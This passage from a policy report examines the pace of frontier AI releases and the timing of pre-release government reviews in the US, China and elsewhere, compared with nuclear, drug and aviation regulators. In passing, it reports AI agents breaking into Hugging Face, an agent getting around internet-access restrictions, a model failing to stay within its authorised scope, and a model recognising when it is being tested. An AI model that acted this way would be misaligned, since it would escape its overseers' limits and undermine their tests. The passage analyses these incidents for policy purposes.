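Seven weeks is close to OpenAI's median of eight, which is unsurprising because OpenAI released most of the recent leading models. It would be a bad estimate for Google, which took first place only once between August 2025 and June 2026. The figure is more useful for judging the commercial cost of delay. A company that held back a record-setting model for two months would typically find a better one already on sale.

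### Whether the pace has changed

In this small sample, flagship releases have slowed since spring 2026. OpenAI's three most recent intervals between flagships were 77, 56 and 75 days, compared with 56, 28 and 49 for the three before. Anthropic's last two were 84 and 69 days, compared with 42 and 12 for the two before. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 17 November 2026, but none did so especially soon after its previous one.

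Cheaper models have multiplied in the meantime. OpenAI released new general-purpose models on five dates between 3 September and 17 November: first Astra, then Sol and Luna together, then GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2. The gaps were 19, 7, 27 and 22 days. In the 75 days after GPT-5 came out in 2025, OpenAI released new models on only three dates, counting the GPT-5 release itself.

One reason is that developers now release each advance in models at different prices. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for Astra, to bring the same improvements to faster, cheaper models. A regulator that had already examined Astra might be able to reuse much of that work when reviewing Sol and Luna, as the NRC did with the second Hermes reactor. But it would have to check that the safeguards worked equally well in the smaller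 models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 1 December that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports. He was talking about models' capabilities, which can grow faster even while flagship models are released less often, if each one is a bigger step. Reviewers would then have more to examine in each one.

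### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

Release dates depend partly on when a model is ready and partly on what its developer decides. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

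Despite the pause, GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6. That equals OpenAI's median interval between releases. The pause may have delayed later models instead, or the company may have made up the time. In either case, a developer can stop training for two weeks without visibly delaying its next release.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It released GPT-6.1 Sol within days. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because, Reuters reported, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

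OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, as Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports. The cancellation left a gap of 75 days between flagship releases. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on, say, 15 October and kept the same date for GPT-6.2 Astra, the gaps would have been 42 and 33 days, and its median for the whole period would have been 53 days instead of 56.

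Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Meta and OpenAI each decided for themselves how long to delay and when the problem was solved. Their delays show that a developer can survive a few extra weeks, but they do not show that it could survive a delay of unknown length while its rivals continued.

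Competition also seems to influence release dates. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February, and November's three flagship models came out within nine days. This could be chance, but a company with a finished model has a reason to release it before a rival draws attention away. If companies time their releases partly in response to rivals, a rule that delayed all of them equally would hurt each one less than a delay it faced alone.

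### How long developers test

The interval between releases does not show how long a developer tests each model, because the developer can test one while training the next. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and said it had spent more than six months in between making the model safer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had since begun giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

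For o3, "four months of testing" and the reported "less than a week" could both be accurate. OpenAI announced the model almost four months before releasing it, but developers keep training a model after they announce it, and testers may see the final version only at the end. Similarly, a nuclear applicant and its regulator can report different durations for the same review.

For some 2026 models, the knowledge cutoff and release date show the longest that testing could have taken. Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin, so its training data include material from that month. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The company therefore had at most a little over five months to test the finished model, which is shorter than GPT-4's testing period, and it had less if training continued into the summer.

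OpenAI may have had much less time to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It had under two months if it finished training the model only after giving up on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have started testing earlier if it was developing both models at once.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on the day of release, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. After testing showed that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. According to thezvi, this solved only part of the problem.

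OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that behaves better under test than in ordinary use could pass a long evaluation as easily as a short one, so extra weeks of testing would help only if testers used them to find out how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

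## Government reviews of AI models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process for the US government to examine a new frontier model for up to 30 days before outside customers get it. His administration has kept the detailed rules secret. Before those rules were ready, the government delayed one major release that summer and took another model off the market.

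### Executive Order 14409

The order gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development.

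The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that the partners can use the model to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The public gets access after the partners do. Some accounts leave out the partner stage. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a submission up to 30 days before public release.

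The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does, so general release could come several weeks after the government's 30 days end. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 March and its trusted partners access on 31 March. If the partners have the model for 30 days before general release, the public gets it on 30 April, 60 days after the government's review began.

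Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, and some companies reportedly wanted 14 days. The median interval between flagship releases is 56 days at OpenAI and 70 days at Anthropic, both longer than 30 days but shorter than 90. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

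The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws, such as export controls, and Congress could still create a licence.

The 30-day period is incomplete as a review clock. The NSA first decides whether a model is covered, a step much like an acceptance review, and that decision has no time limit. The order does not mention pauses or extensions. The government does not have to reach a verdict, so it has no deadline for one. If the government does not respond within the 30 days, the developer may release the model, but it was also legally free to do so on day one.

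### Two delays in summer 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Within days the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security while the controls were in place. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

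Rasser gives the length of the shutdown as 18 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives 19, perhaps because she counts both the first day and the last. The government had no deadline for a decision, and Anthropic had not applied for anything and had no published standard to meet. Members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal basis of the controls, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued.

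The government's testers seem to have had little say in the decision. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently examined the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision mainly to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

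Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after what De Mooy describes as a two-week gated rollout. Government records, discussed below, include messages telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, two weeks before the general release, so it probably concerned GPT-5.6. De Mooy writes that by early August about 100 organisations had early access under these arrangements, and the government had not published its criteria for choosing them.

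GPT-5.6 came 77 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, and the two-week gated rollout accounts for only part of that gap. Without the gated rollout, the gap would have been about 63 days, still longer than the company's median of 56. During those two weeks, OpenAI still had some customers for the model, whereas Anthropic lost all access to a product that people were already using. De Mooy points out that universities, hospitals and banks learned from the shutdown that the government could switch off a supplier without warning.

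Both episodes make it harder to call the later framework voluntary. Developers can legally refuse to submit a model, but they have seen the government remove a competitor's model from the market. De Mooy thinks companies probably judge that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Mondaq likewise expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

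### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the government finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented the framework to invited companies and told them it would remain private.

What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended or heard about those briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that:

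- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly
- the developer would store the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, restrict its own employees' access and log who used it
- officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review
- officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release

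The limit on employees could burden a developer more than the wait, because it would interrupt the internal use that normally comes before a release. It would also reduce the risk of harm from that use, which a check before public release would not otherwise cover.

When developers submit a nearly finished model, officials test something close to what customers will get. But this leaves officials less room to start early, as the FDA can with rolling submissions. If testers see only the final version, their 30 days fall at the end of development, when a delay is most likely to push back the release date.

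Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities before release. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did, but it cannot recall downloaded weights. Officials told companies they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

CBS News reported in September that Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. OpenAI released Astra after its usual interval between releases, so the review, which could last up to 30 days, did not visibly slow the company down. Nobody has disclosed how long the review took or what the testers found, and the government is not required to report its results.

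#### Reasons for secrecy

Officials defend the secrecy by saying that it protects national security and that the framework will change as the technology develops, Mitchell reports. A White House spokesperson added that the government doesn't have to broadcast material just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

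The government gave fuller reasons for withholding the framework after a lawsuit. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply of 30 October, which said that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government argues that disclosing it could gravely damage national security. It also relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on the confidentiality of internal advice.

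Another 28 records identify trusted partners, and the government says it drew these names from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a plausible reason to withhold the names, but it does not apply to the rules of the review.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. The distinction seems right. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and a published list of weaknesses could help attackers. Knowing when a 30-day period starts probably would not help them.

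Secrecy may also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme, because those that did not attend the briefings know too little about what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

#### De Mooy's proposed clock

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. But she objects that nobody can tell when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She wants a fixed maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to restrict it and stated their reasons.

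She would allow five possible outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while the developer supplies more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

The government would have to explain each decision in writing, with reference to published standards, and a developer could appeal to another authority. It would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Nobody can calculate such figures for the current framework, whereas NOPSEMA publishes counts of the safety cases it accepts and the notices it issues on time.

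De Mooy also wants developers to know before training ends whether their models will need review. For decades, US export rules set public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can measure in advance. It is a rough guide at best, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing, and further training at the end can add abilities without taking a model over the threshold.

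Release by default would be a form of deemed permission, which carries the risk that an understaffed agency lets a model through without reviewing it. That risk matters less in a voluntary scheme, because a developer can already release its model without waiting for an answer. In such a scheme, De Mooy's rule would mainly stop officials from using informal pressure to extend a review.

### The American AI Security Act

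Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, which would make reviews compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk.

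Under the proposal Gottheimer announced in September, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend that once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

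This review could block a release, but the release would be deemed permitted if the NSA missed its deadline. Developers could plan around a maximum of 60 days, which operators waiting for NOPSEMA and companies waiting for the FDA cannot do. The public would bear the risk of a missed deadline. An overworked NSA could avoid missing one without examining a model thoroughly, either by extending the period or by making cautious recommendations on the evidence it had.

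Sixty days would be a tight schedule by other regulators' standards. The FDA's first seven voucher approvals took an average of 52 days from filing, and its reviewers were already familiar with most of those drugs. Reviewing an AI model would involve very different work, so the comparison is only rough.

The bill covers new models and "substantial modifications" to existing ones, so the number of reviews would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department's regulations define that phrase. If a cheaper version of a reviewed model counted as a substantial modification, OpenAI would have needed several reviews in autumn 2026 instead of one or two. If it did not, models such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which met OpenAI's highest category for cyber risk, might not be reviewed.

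Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill went to the House intelligence committee and the House energy and commerce committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, S.5616, would instead have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. Gottheimer and Lawler would give the examination to an existing intelligence agency, which has staff with security clearances and expertise in cyberattacks but discloses much less about its work than a civilian regulator normally does.

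### China's filing requirement

China requires something close to permission for many public AI services. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. A company has ten working days from the launch of its service to file, and the regulator has 30 working days, about six weeks, to register a complete filing. If documents are missing, the regulator must refuse registration and explain why within the same period. The rules allow registration after launch, but in practice the regulator has expected companies offering large language models to the public to complete registration before launch.

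The whole process can take much longer than 30 working days because the legal period covers only one attempt, as with an offshore safety case. A company that fails also needs time to make corrections. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time, for reasons the company found unclear, and passed on the second attempt after a process lasting months.

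Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, gave access to selected users, and opened it to the public on 31 August. Those five and a half months are a rough upper limit on how long an early review took. The filing cannot explain the whole wait, because the 2023 rules had been in force for only 16 days when the chatbot opened to the public. Baidu was also still improving the product.

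China also reuses some earlier approvals, so the national regulator does not have to examine the same model again for every application that uses it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Applications built on a registered model can go through a simpler procedure with a local office, and 105 applications or features did so in 2024.

The Chinese process focuses on illegal and politically sensitive content. A company must test its model on large sets of questions and show that the model refuses most of the forbidden ones without refusing too many harmless ones. A review for cyberattack or weapons capabilities would need different experts and tests, so Chinese filing times are a weak guide to how long such a review would take.

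### Reports without permission

The European Union and California require developers to report on frontier models but let them release the models without waiting for a reply. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

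A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice prepares a report on a model's risks and safeguards and normally sends it to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The office has no deadline for reviewing the report because the company does not need its approval to release the model. The office can ask for more information, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

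California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can therefore learn about a problem quickly, but the model may already be in use by then.

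A draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a similar approach. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which would probably affect SB 53.

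In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies announced dates for audits, internal controls and board committee meetings, but no deadline for the government to review a model.

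The next table therefore leaves out these reporting arrangements and compares only the three that give a government a period to examine a model or service.

| Arrangement | What starts the clock | What pauses or extends it | What meets it | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework: up to 30 days | Apparently, the government gets access | The order provides for neither | The order requires no decision | The developer remains legally free to release |
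| American AI Security Act, if passed: 30 days | The NSA's evaluation period begins | One extension of 30 days | A completed review, with any recommendations | The developer may deploy the model |
| China's algorithm filing: 30 working days | The regulator receives the filing | A refused company can file again | Registration, or refusal with reasons | No automatic registration |

### The testers

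CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about a sixth of what NuScale expected to pay for the NRC's review of one reactor design. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, Transformer reports.

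By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. Developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers could see capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. The centre signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. If it did nearly all its evaluations after that, it completed about two a month.

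AISI said in late 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years, or between one and two a month. Its total is not directly comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI counts evaluations and one model may go through several. Still, both institutes conduct tests at about the rate that the three largest US developers release flagship models. These counts do not measure whether each test is thorough enough to support a decision.

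Neither total shows how long a single test takes. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They cautioned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of both might have changed their conclusions. A good estimate would require knowing when testers got access, how many people tested the model and whether they received the final version, but governments seldom publish all three.

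Neither institute can stop a release, but AISI appears to have more influence. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable describe vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported problems privately. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot judge its work by what it publishes.

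AISI depends on developers' willingness to share their models with a foreign government. In October, it was still unclear whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing covered models, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). If it does, the United States would lose the benefit of a larger institute's tests when its own testers have stopped publishing.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House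 office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

A tester that answers to political officials could be pressured to pass a model from a favoured company or to find fault with one from a company the administration dislikes. Published criteria and written reasons would make such pressure easier to detect, but the current framework gives the public neither.

Congress may give CAISI more money. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI could use more resources but that recruitment was difficult because the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector. He wants them to work for the government temporarily.

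## When a quick review becomes a rubber stamp

A review is a rubber stamp if its outcome would have been the same had the evidence been bad. The length of a review is not enough to show whether it was one. The NRC spent 18 months on TerraPower's safety review, but to tell whether it was a rubber stamp, we would need to know what staff would have done if, for example, the cooling calculations had been wrong.

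People also use "rubber stamp" for reviews that are merely fast, lenient or usually favourable. A fast review is still real if a serious flaw would have prevented approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts less proof than usual, but it would reject a cancer drug that had no effect on tumours, so the review may be sound even though the standard is low. A regulator that approves almost everything may be receiving good applications.

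In 2007, GAO investigators tested the NRC by inventing a company and applying for a licence to buy radioactive material of the kind used in industrial gauges. The NRC issued the licence in 28 days without visiting the company. As a check on whether the applicant existed, its review was a rubber stamp. The investigators also applied in Maryland, which licenses such material itself, but withdrew after officials said they would inspect the premises and that the process could take seven months. The inspection would have exposed the fraud and taken only a day of that time.

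### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose 100 companies apply for a permit and 20 of them have bad evidence. A careful regulator finds all 20 and tells those companies. Twelve withdraw, eight repair their applications, and the regulator approves the remaining 88. A careless regulator approves all 100 unread. Both can report that they approved every application they ruled on.

The FDA never formally refused thalidomide, so its most famous success would not appear in a count of its refusals. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe malformations in babies, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application.

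A low approval rate does not prove that a regulator weighs the evidence, either. A regulator that rejected one application in five at random would look strict, even though the evidence had no influence on its decisions.

Other signs are more useful, although each can mislead when taken alone.

| Sign | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, with reasons | The regulator can and does say no | Weak applicants may withdraw first; a refusal may concern paperwork |
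| Conditions attached to a permission | Reviewers found something that the application left open | Some conditions are standard text that every applicant gets |
| Design changes during the review | The product is different because someone examined it | The company may have found the problem itself, or changed the design for its customers |
| Problems found after approval | They reveal what reviewers missed | Rare failures take years to appear, and only if someone looks for them |

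NuScale's changes to its emergency valve system during the NRC's review are an example of the third sign. But NuScale had applied before it finished testing the valve, and it might have made some of the changes without the review.

### The refusal of Oklo's application

Oklo, a Californian company, applied on 11 March 2020 for a combined licence to build and run a very small reactor, the Aurora, at the Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC refused the application on 6 January 2022. The refusal letter, NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), describes what happened in between.

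| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 | Oklo applies |
| 5 June 2020 | The NRC accepts the application, names four subjects on which it needs more information, and allows five months to resolve them |
| 30 October 2020 | Oklo answers the NRC's written questions |
| 17 November 2020 | The NRC finds the answers insufficient and extends this first step |
| 2 December 2020 | Oklo asks the NRC to pause the review |
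| 2 July 2021 | Oklo sends two general reports on its methods |
| 5 August 2021 | The NRC lists what the reports lack |
| October 2021 | Oklo sends revised reports |
| 6 January 2022 | The NRC rejects the reports and refuses the application |

Two subjects were still unresolved when the review ended. One was the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident Oklo considered plausible enough to analyse. The other was which parts of the plant its safety depended on. Oklo asserted that it needed no specially classified safety equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. Staff wanted to see how the company had reached that conclusion, but according to the letter, they received concepts instead of a method they could check.

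GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022) points out that the NRC made no finding about the reactor's safety, so the refusal is not evidence that the Aurora was dangerous. It does show that the NRC would not give permission merely because time had passed and the applicant was keen. The case does not show whether staff would have caught an accident analysis that was complete but wrong.

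Oklo took a more generous view of the episode, telling POWER that everyone had new things to learn because its application was the first the NRC had ever accepted for an advanced plant. The company said it was eager to continue, and the NRC left it free to apply again.

Oklo's case is visible partly because the NRC departed from its usual procedure. When an application has large gaps, staff normally send the applicant a list of them and wait, generally for no more than six months, before inviting it to withdraw. Under that procedure, Oklo would have withdrawn as other companies did, and nobody would cite its case as a refusal. Instead, the NRC devised a special two-step review for Oklo, in which it would accept the application first and fill the gaps afterwards.

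That flexibility also accounts for much of the 22 months. By 5 June 2020, 86 days after Oklo applied, the staff knew they could not schedule a full review with the information they had. If they had declined the application that day, the decision would have been based on the same gaps and taken less than three months. Seven of the later months passed between Oklo's request for a pause and its new reports. A quick refusal can be as genuine as a slow one, and it tells the applicant sooner what to fix.

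### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, took more than five years to review the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for permission to sell the plane in January 2012, and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017. The first crash came 19 months later, in October 2018, when a Lion Air flight went down 13 minutes after take-off. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

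The 737 MAX was the 12th version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing therefore sought an amended certificate, and the review focused on what had changed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

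MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In both crashes, a false reading triggered MCAS and the crew could not recover.

#### Who did the checking

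The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work, because it has too few engineers to check every component of every aircraft. Under its arrangement with Boeing, a unit of Boeing employees checked whether designs met the rules and certified many of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA chose which subjects to keep for itself, so it had to know which ones were dangerous.

The FAA did not know enough about Boeing's MCAS software. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. They had agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

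Investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA was too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about it, to assess it independently. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors. The last refers to Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

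Those were the findings of Democratic staff, and not every inquiry condemned delegation. A committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound in principle and that treating the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. This is compatible with the other findings, because delegation can work for familiar parts and still fail when the regulator can learn which parts are unfamiliar only from the manufacturer.

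The FAA issued the certificate even though the evidence on the MCAS hazard was bad, so we don't have to guess whether bad evidence would have stopped it. The same review may have been genuine for the engines or the landing gear, so it makes more sense to apply the term "rubber stamp" to the review of a particular hazard than to a whole review. Another year at the end would have helped only if someone at the FAA had used it to examine MCAS.

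The FAA's second review of the MAX contrasts with its first. The agency grounded the plane for 20 months from March 2019. Before letting it fly again, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from two sensors and to limit how often MCAS could activate. It also required new training for pilots. The agency had no new power to refuse approval, but it now knew which system to examine, and every other aviation authority was watching.

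### The dispute over the NRC's faster reviews

Since May 2025 the NRC has worked to 18-month milestones for new reactors, and critics say the agency is becoming a rubber stamp. E&E News reported in *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

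*Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing* (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025) reports that David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed to senators in September 2025 that an official had used the phrase. E&E's sources had named Adam Blake as the speaker, but Wright named Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer. Wright said he had replied that the NRC would not approve anything it had not reviewed and found safe, and that the officials accepted this. The remark concerned reactors that another department had already approved, a narrower group than all those on an 18-month schedule.

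#### Political pressure

The NRC's commissioners decide on reactor licences, and in 2025 the White House removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, before his term ended. Hanson called his removal illegal. At the September hearing Matthew Marzano, another Democratic commissioner, said the NRC would not license a reactor that failed its safety standards, but that he might lose his job for refusing a licence. His colleague Bradley Crowell said he could be fired on any day "for reasons unknown".

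The White House also reviews the NRC's significant new rules before they take effect. Wright thought the agency had submitted 18 actions for review by then. When a senator asked whether the White House could change the NRC's rules and decisions, he said he was not certain. Reporting reproduced in beSpacific's *DOGE goes nuclear* describes a separate meeting that Cohen convened in Idaho, where Energy Department officials were told to assume the NRC would do whatever they said.

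Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told CNN that the danger was comparable to Japan before the Fukushima accident, where years of collusion between government and operator had let safety problems go unnoticed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Nilsen also reported an internal proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours at operating plants by 40%, though inspectors permanently based at plants would stay. Inspections are one of the main ways to find what a licence review missed, so cutting them would make the agency's mistakes harder to see.

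#### Staff losses

Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees and hired 59 in the 16 months to May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors and wants them licensed promptly, called the departure of so many senior people "highly concerning".

Crowell gave a reason to doubt that the fast reviews would last. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, he said staff were meeting their targets because they were handling applications almost one at a time. He expected trouble when several arrived at once for different technologies, and he doubted that the agency had the right skills for some of them. GAO (2026) reported in June that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations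 GAO had identified in May 2025. One concern was whether the agency would have enough knowledgeable staff to license advanced reactors.

A later GAO study is more reassuring, at least as described in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary defending the changes. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. The NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations. Most of the officials and outside parties GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. GAO also thought it was too soon to assess whether more efficient methods had made up for the losses. The interviews are weak evidence of whether reviewers would notice an error.

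#### The NRC's reply

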